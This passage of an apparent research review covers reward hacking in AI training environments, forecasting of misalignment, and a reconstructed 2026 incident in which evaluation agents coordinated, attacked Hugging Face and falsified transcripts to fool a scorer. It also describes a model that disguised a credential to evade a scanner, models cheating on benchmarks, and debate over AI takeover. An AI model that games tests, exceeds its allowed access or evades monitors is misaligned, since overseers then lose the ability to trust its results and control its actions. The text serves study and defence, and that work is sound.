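| A constant answer scores well | A graphics driver that reports failure every time | 16 |
| The agent delegates the work | A server "written in Rust" that launches a Python program | 15 |
| The solution is available somewhere | The real repair, still in the project's history | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong thing | Losing play that earns as much as winning play | 11 |
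| The agent stores answers | A table of outputs for the public test programs | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues report that they first found many types of problem in rollouts, not by reviewing the code. The reviewers may have missed a problem because they had never thought of that class of failure, or because they knew the class well but didn't notice that a particular environment had it. The second explanation at least partly fits the Rust server. Its designers had set up a barrier to stop programs from handing the work to another program, but nobody knew that the barrier had never worked.

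In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The designers realised that an agent might store the correct outputs for the public test programs instead of writing a real compiler, so they also tested each compiler on copies of those programs with different names and spacing. Even so, a specific strategy of this kind still succeeded.

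One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When the team altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them. The team thinks the only complete fix is to use new programs for every test.

The team also recorded a prediction of a strategy that it had not seen any agent use. An agent with enough control of its workspace could replace several of the inspection programs together so that they hid its other changes. Whether the prediction was good depends on what later agents do.

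### Closing one route and opening another

Fixing a loophole doesn't always reduce hacking. In OpenSWE, a collection of coding tasks, each project's stored history contained the real repair, and the team removed it. A later audit found that the AI had downloaded the project or the repair from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

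This is unsurprising, because an agent had little to gain from looking online while the history held the answer. Once the history no longer held it, most attempts scored almost nothing, so the few that found the answer online stood out and training reinforced them. In a second collection, 11 of the 19 sessions that got full marks did so through internet downloads.

Some tasks need to install software, so the team could not disconnect every environment. Instead, it built rules that allow some downloads and block others. These rules had to cover copies of the same project under other names.

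Zarov and colleagues conclude that designers should secure the property they care about and not just block each route as it appears. If a program must be the agent's own work, for example, they check its source code and how the agent built it. A designer who has foreseen the class of failure can do this even if she can't list the routes.

Neither Xiaomi nor Zarov and colleagues give separate counts of what each stage found, so their published numbers don't show how much of the trouble the checks before launch prevented. Suppose audits during a run find 100 loopholes. The earlier checks caught 90 percent of the known total if they found 900, but only about 9 percent if they found 10.

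In 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks that Zarov and colleagues used, the finished solution was still in the project's files. It isn't clear whether this tests Xiaomi's search, because the company's hack agent may not have screened these tasks, or these versions of them. The finding may reflect a difference between what the company trained on and what it released.

### How results depend on the searcher

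Two other audits measured how many tasks an AI system could cheat on if it tried. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, examined 1,860 tasks from five collections in which an agent works by typing commands. They told three leading models to pass each task's checks without doing the task, and did not show them the checking code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. An AI judge decided which successes were hacks, and people who reviewed the first 49 of these tasks found no mistakes in its decisions.

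Many tasks had several loopholes. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual screen that supported three picture sizes. The models found three independent ways to fake it: empty software packages, a dummy process with the right name, and a substitute program that printed the expected sizes. A designer who foresaw and blocked only one of these would have left the other two open.

The 22 percent figure depends on those three models as much as on the tasks. Rajan (2026) shows this in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* by changing the attacker and keeping the tasks the same. He took 49 software bugs from a well-known benchmark and asked a model for repairs that would pass the tests without fixing the bugs. He called a task hackable if a repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the official repair on some input.

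Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, found that 22.4 percent of the tasks were hackable. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an average of 57.8 percent over three runs. It found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run and 35 across all three, so even the stronger attacker missed at least six each time. A developer who ran the older model once and repaired everything it found would have left most of the hackable tasks unrepaired.

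Some of these differences may be harmless. In the runs with the stronger attacker, only 21.8 percent of tasks had a wrong repair that failed on an input described in the bug report. An audit can also raise false alarms. When Rajan did not show the attacker the official repair, 31 percent of the "exploits" that passed were that same repair.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether having a weaker model search for exploits protects against a stronger one. Developers face this problem when they prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researchers first moved the checking code to a separate workspace that the agent could not edit. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model, then searched for exploits and repaired them in up to 15 rounds. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked 102 of the repaired tasks.

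| State of the tasks | Attacks that succeeded, checking code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, checking code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Checking code moved | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The weaker model's work helped, mostly early on, but an attacker that could read the checking code still succeeded more than half the time. The loop stops early when the weaker model finds no further exploit within its budget, so a final round with no exploits is weak evidence about what a stronger model would find. These experimental results support Xiaomi's warning about its own search.

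Knowing about old exploits was an unreliable guide. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4 percent of attempts when the researchers told it about published exploits and 69.9 percent when they didn't. After they moved the checking code, it succeeded in 18.3 percent of attempts with the hints and 30.1 percent without them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed advice becomes less relevant when the environment changes. Designers who rely on a catalogue of old exploits could have the same problem, although the experiment tested only AI attackers.

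### Forecasting when a hack will take over

Auditors look for loopholes. Some researchers instead assume that a loophole will remain and try to forecast how it will affect training.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using two small language models and two known loopholes. One loophole lets the model write and pass its own test, and the other lets it store the answers to the examples it has seen.

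Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training doesn't always reach onset sooner, because onset also depends on the training recipe: the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

Training can reinforce a hack only after it has happened, so more attempts per problem give hacking an earlier start. If a model hacks a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one hack in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent. In 64 attempts it is about 47 percent. In the real runs, hacking did start earlier when there were more attempts per problem.

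Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the workings of the language model and tracks only its behaviour. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that the next attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. It then repeats two steps. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts from those probabilities, and it updates the probabilities according to what it drew. In simplified form, the update is

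*S*(next) ∝ *α* × *S*(now) + *β*.

Here *S* stands for the probabilities. The factor *α* strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and *β* adds new ones, including some that spread from one problem to another. The simulator learns from real training runs how both depend on the batch. The sign ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so that the three probabilities add up to 1.

For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast the median onset for eight new recipes on the larger one. The typical forecast was off by 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent, because onset varies so much between identical runs.

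The forecasts were also useful. The researchers designed several problem orders to delay hacking and picked four that looked promising in the simulator. In real training, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders.

SimHack forecasts only hacks that the researchers already know how to detect. It sorts every attempt into one of three fixed categories, and its forecasts use the same pool of problems as the runs it learned from. If the larger model had developed a third kind of hack, SimHack could not have forecast it.

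Forecasting behavior in a different environment may be harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and counted how often 12 models used them. How often a model used one loophole was a poor guide to how often it would use another. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 40 percent of its trials. Because the researchers planted all the loopholes, this study doesn't test the discovery of new ones either.

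### Forecasting whether training will make a failure worse

Training can also cause failures with no obvious connection to the task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on examples with one narrow flaw makes it misbehave much more broadly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for testing whether anyone can predict such effects from the training examples. It contains more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of examples and 16 types of failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Each question asks how likely it is that fine-tuning a given model on a given set of examples will make one type of failure clearly more common.

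The researchers found the right answers by fine-tuning the models and testing them before and after with 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure. Each question has one misaligned option. A failure counts as worse if the model picks that option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

They scored the forecasts with several measures, including AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If you pick at random one case in which the failure got worse and one in which it didn't, AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability. Perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

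The researchers asked 17 leading language models directly for forecasts. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so the best was only moderately better than guessing and the worst was no better. When the models about to be fine-tuned forecast their own behaviour, they did no better, scoring 0.448.

The researchers' own method scored 0.801, which means it still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round. An AI agent reads the examples and rates how consistently they push towards the named failure and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that failure got worse in earlier experiments and how often the model already chose the misaligned option.

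A developer needs a forecast's probabilities to be about right, as well as its ranking. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities as the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Failures got worse in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster who said 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. The method scored 0.134, a modest improvement.

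The test was demanding because the researchers held back the five most capable models and some of the sets of examples. But each forecaster received a definition of the failure and ten sample questions about it, which made the test easier. Chen and colleagues leave predicting unknown failures to future work. They suggest that the rating for general misbehaviour might help, since it rose with the number of different failures that appeared.

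It is also unclear how well multiple-choice answers represent ordinary behaviour. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the fine-tuned models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in longer conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How well people predict a model's choices

Most of these forecasts came from machines, but in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what an AI model would do and paid them for accuracy. The subjects first made a series of economic choices for themselves, which involved taking risks, waiting for a larger payment, sharing money or playing against someone else. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same situations.

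In every problem, the subjects' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to their own average choice than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual subjects also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. Subjects who had used AI more were no more accurate. The subjects were considerably better at predicting other people, even though they projected their own choices onto people about as strongly as onto the model.

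He and colleagues describe the two errors with a formula for what a person expects the model to do:

prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (model's choice − average human choice).

The number *ρ* measures how far people project their own preferences, and *r* measures how much of the real difference between the model and people they expect. A person with correct beliefs has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1.

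For example, suppose people invest 40 dollars on average in a risky project and the model invests 70. A woman who would invest 60 herself, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, predicts 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 56 dollars, which is 14 too low. If she stopped projecting her own preferences (*ρ* = 0), she would predict 46 dollars, which is 24 too low.

The CoastRunners team may have made a similar mistake when it expected the boat to race as a person would. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about designers. The subjects had no special knowledge of how GPT-4o was trained, they predicted ordinary choices rather than exploits, and GPT-4o is an old model. People may still project their own choices onto newer models, even if those models choose differently from GPT-4o, because the tendency doesn't depend on what the model chooses.

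### Which grade of foresight each result tests

The table sorts these results by the grade of anticipation that each one tests.

| Source | Who predicted or searched | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | People | Exact actions | Predictions closer to human choices than to the model's |
| Xiaomi | Staff, then an AI agent | Concrete strategy | The agent found many routes that staff had not seen |
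| Zarov and colleagues | Designers and reviewers | Failure class and concrete strategy | Many types of problem first found in rollouts |
| Zeng and colleagues | AI attackers | Concrete strategy, by machine search | 22 percent of tasks exploitable |
| Rajan | AI attackers | Concrete strategy, by machine search | 22.4 or 57.8 percent of tasks hackable, depending on the attacker |
| Deng and colleagues | A simulator | Timing of a known failure | Median onset off by 11.3 percent |
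| Roth and colleagues | Nobody, but rates compared | Frequency of known failures | One rate a poor guide to another |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models and a statistical method | Change in the frequency of a named failure | AUROC of 0.48 to 0.65 when asked directly, 0.801 for the method |

The best forecasts are for failures that somebody had already named. SimHack and AlignmentForecastBench both start from a known failure class, so neither shows that anyone can discover a new one before training. Xiaomi's work and that of Zarov and colleagues come closer to testing this, and the people in those studies missed a good deal. But neither team reports how many loopholes its staff had foreseen and closed, and the same omission makes the catalogues hard to interpret.

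Xiaomi's staff cleaned the environments before the hack agent searched them, so the routes they blocked were in effect a list of predicted exploits. They could have tested these predictions by also running the agent on a few uncleaned copies and counting how many of the exploits it found were already on the list.

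## How recent agent incidents were reconstructed

Some AI behaviour gets past every check developers make beforehand, and people then have to work out what happened. With the CoastRunners boat, they only had to watch a recording. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company over three days, and investigators were still revising their account of the attack six weeks later.

Understanding an incident like this takes four steps:

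- *Noticing* that something unusual has happened.
- *Attributing* it to a particular AI system.
- *Reconstructing* what the system did, and in what order.
- *Explaining* the aim, meaning the result that the actions were directed at.

People can complete one step and get stuck on another. A company may notice an intruder without knowing that it is an AI, or have a full list of an agent's actions without knowing their purpose. The legibility claim mainly concerns the last two steps, which can't begin until someone notices the incident.

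### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in environments it meant to keep isolated, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

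The test's developers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied their software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained administrator access to parts of its systems and copied private data and code. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

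The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

| Step | When people managed it | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 July | At OpenAI, a security alert |
| Attributing | 20 July | Stolen credentials that both companies recognised |
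| Reconstructing | Mostly by 26 August | Logs and messages, read largely by AI |
| Explaining | Still unsettled on 26 August | The agents' written reasoning, read largely by AI |

### Noticing and attributing

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before 19 July, and the company's technical report of August 2026 describes three occasions. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

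On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff found signs that somebody had gained administrator control of it. Staff then rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Rogero writes that OpenAI didn't know about the activity until the July crash, but according to OpenAI's own report, staff had worked out in June what the agents were doing. Even after the crash, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. People at OpenAI could follow the agents' steps but misjudged how serious the result might be.

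OpenAI says that it could have responded earlier "with the benefit of hindsight", but the June responders identified the behaviour at the time. It is harder to say whether they should have stopped the run, because a fair judgement would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

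Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents' activity inside its own network, but that activity had played no part in the attack.

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software service. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

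Attributing the attack took about a day once OpenAI was looking, and it required no theory about what the agents wanted. But it happened a week after the attack ended, and only because of an alert about something else. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that weekend, the two companies might have taken longer to compare their records.

Actions may be harder to attribute when one system continues what another began. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. A full account of what the later agents did has to include the earlier model's work, even though that model was not running in their evaluation.

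### Reconstructing the actions

Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were only that long, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits.

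They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. They say it would have been "completely infeasible" to do a similar investigation in that time without AI, but they also describe the agents as unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

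The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the change sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators did not catch it misleading them on purpose but could not rule it out.

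OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that they covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators had an AI analyst trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. The analyst found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and probably the right agent for six more.

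The larger set added detail and also changed their understanding. They had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but they now learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record.

Agents had worked on ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the test's automated scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, yet an earlier search for deception had missed them. Better fakes would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the investigators' transcripts, unless OpenAI and the investigators are referring to different logs.

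Even so, the investigators could often tell which agent made a discovery, which agents copied it and when the others joined in. Some questions remain open, including why a large share of the agents, among them the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once around 01:30 on 12 July.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark.

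### Explaining the aim

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. The first public explanation was that they wanted the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI also reported in August that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

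The best argument for their reading is that the agents could already produce the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to get past this check.

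OpenAI had not set up the check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking anyone. So someone who knew exactly how the scorer worked, and had a perfect list of the agents' actions, would still have found the attack baffling. To explain it, investigators also had to discover that the agents wrongly believed the check existed.

AI analysts examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

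| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures imply that at least 86 agents had both of the first two motives. The analysts judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check the classification carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want a record of an earlier attempt to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI and the investigators may therefore disagree more about which motive was the main one than about what the agents were looking for.

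Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They joined hoping to find something useful, or because others were already involved. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent like that may not have had a more specific aim to reconstruct.

Impossible tasks may help explain why the agents were so ready to look for a way round the task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This evidence doesn't depend on anything the agents wrote about their motives, but it may exaggerate the effect, since an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board.

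OpenAI also looked for causes in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

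### Written reasoning as evidence

Explanations of the agents' aims rely heavily on their written reasoning, often called the chain of thought. It shows what an agent wrote while choosing an action, such as running a command, whereas an action log shows only what the agent did.

The chain of thought is more text from the same model, not a direct record of the computation that produced the action. It can leave out the real cause or give a reason that made no difference. For example, an agent might write that it is joining an attack to help others, when it would have joined anyway because training had rewarded it for accepting other agents' requests. One OpenAI researcher suggested that such training could explain why agents followed each other's instructions, but the investigators did not test this.

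There are some grounds to trust the agents' written reasoning in this incident. The agents made great efforts to falsify their recorded actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. They also wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which an agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to write. This evidence makes deliberate disguise less likely, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was complete.

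Other models often give no reason at all. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 28 percent of reward-hacking episodes included no explicit rationale. He also describes evidence that penalising models for suspicious reasoning during training can teach them to hide it while they continue to hack. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

To test what the agents wrote about their aims, researchers could run the same agents again in a sealed copy of the environment and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and attacked nothing, the original agents' mistaken belief about the scorer must have mattered. Wijk and colleagues could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away after the incident.

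In another experiment, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside an ExploitGym task could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they had the tools and instructions of its public products. This helps with prevention, but it doesn't show what the agents in July were trying to achieve.

In a much less serious case, developers could find a cause without relying on a model's own account. In early 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a reward model, a system that scores outputs during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures than to similar ones that did not. OpenAI then trained new models on some of the resulting text, which strengthened the habit. Anyone with access to the reward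 model could check whether it favoured mentions of these creatures by comparing the scores.

### Recognising cheating without knowing what it means

In June, a few weeks before the attack, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to evaluate. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

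METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. It could identify these attempts, but the result depended on how it counted them. The middle column below illustrates this with ten invented runs, in which a model passes four honestly, cheats in three and fails three. The last column gives the real estimates, as R&D World reports them.

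| How cheating runs count | Pass rate in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 4 out of 10 | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | 7 out of 10 | Over 270 hours |
| Not at all | 4 out of 7 | 71 hours |

In the invented example, the model's pass rate is below 50 percent under the first rule and above it under the other two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating runs removed much of the evidence from the longest tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

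When a model cheats on a task, the transcript shows how it cheated, but not whether it could have done the task honestly. To find out, METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

For measurement purposes, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it did. Evaluators can therefore recognise cheating before anyone has explained the model's motives, just as OpenAI could tell that the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised before anyone agreed on its aim.

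Evaluators can sometimes detect cheating without reading the transcripts. NIST mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly, so any pass had to involve cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up answers online, and their performance fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the tests were available.

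For ordinary tasks, someone or something usually has to read the record of what the model did. Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs had come from finding a known solution. Rogero's review describes a smaller example, in which Anthropic found 18 runs of one evaluation where Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key. Only two succeeded, so a search limited to successful cheating would have missed the other 16.

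## Whether safety needs foresight or can rely on learning from failures

Six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, investigators understood most of it, in time for both companies to change their systems. People who work on AI safety disagree about how far developers can rely on working out why something went wrong and then fixing it. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't work for the failures that matter most. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers can learn a lot from smaller failures along the way, and OpenAI defended a similar view in July 2026.

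### The argument for foresight

Yudkowsky makes his case in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He and Nate Soares repeated the case for a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Applied to strategies that nobody foresaw, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures cannot be undone. A powerful AI whose aims conflict with ours could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to try again.
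2. Such an AI considers options that people don't, so they can't foresee all its strategies or block the ones they missed.
3. People can't catch a harmful strategy by checking the AI's plan, because the plan relies on facts about the world that they don't know.
4. Understanding the strategy after the AI has carried it out comes too late.
5. So for failures of this kind, people have to get something right beforehand.

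Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first occasion on which a failure would be fatal. He expects that people would solve the safety problem if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked.

The conclusion requires people to know which kinds of problem will appear in dangerous systems, but not to predict the AI's concrete strategy, which the second premise says they can't always do. In one approach Yudkowsky describes, developers would list every kind of dangerous problem that will appear later, provoke each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one. This approach requires that the list not leave out any kind of problem.

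Both sides accept that an AI failure could be irreversible. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could irreversibly take power from humanity and that people have to succeed on the first critical try. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets criteria for which capabilities the company should prepare for in advance, and one criterion is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". But Christiano doubts that disaster would come suddenly from a single failure. He expects that other systems would kill people in more boring ways or transform research before any AI could overpower humanity with molecular machines, Yudkowsky's usual example.

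The second premise is too strong, because people can block strategies they have never thought of. Disconnecting a computer from the internet blocks every strategy that needs a connection. However, the barrier has to work as its designers believe. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026 through a mistake in setting up DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had foreseen that models might try to get online, but had missed this gap.

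Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most sharply about the third premise. Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it runs, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. Christiano calls Yudkowsky's pessimism about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in almost every area of research it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. Jan Leike, who led the gridworlds study and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, has also argued that evaluation is easier than generation.

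Their claims apply to somewhat different tasks, since it can be easy to check that a plan works but hard to check that it has no harmful side effects. Christiano acknowledges in a footnote that an AI might tamper with sensors in a way that people wouldn't recognise, even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time. So his general rule about research has exceptions, including some of the cases Yudkowsky worries about.

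The fourth premise is true by definition when a failure is irreversible. It doesn't apply to recoverable failures, and people might learn from those how to prevent the irreversible ones.

### The argument for learning from failures

Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment, the task of making an AI's aims match human intentions, right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also favours small steps, with tests before and after release, over "working backward from hypothetical end states".

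This argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous kinds of failure appear first in weaker systems, on a scale that people survive.
2. People notice them.
3. People understand what went wrong.
4. The repair also covers the next variant.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case that seems to fit all four. OpenAI had built a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of staff used the model, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential to avoid detection.

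OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be low in severity, and restored limited access.

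### Whether dangerous failures give a warning

Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. His main example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of them will first appear after it. He adds that an AI would not seriously consider a takeover until it expected to succeed, so tests on weaker systems could only imitate that situation.

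He also expects AI to gain ability rapidly, which would cause many problems at once, and he cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. They did so late in their history, when technology was advancing too fast for natural selection to respond.

Christiano replies that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though their friendliness might break down far beyond it. He also doesn't expect a sudden jump, because developers train models continuously as their abilities increase. Training also rewards impressive work, so it should weed out a model that hides what it can do. He thinks researchers can study deception before it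 becomes dangerous.

But he concedes that developers can probably sell useful products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late.

OpenAI's experience gives each side some support. The failure appeared on a small scale, as Christiano would expect. But earlier models had given up when they met similar barriers, so tests on those models gave little warning of what this one would do. A developer can keep the damage small by giving a new model little access, but tests on a weaker model can't reveal failures that model isn't capable of. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

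### Whether people notice and understand in time

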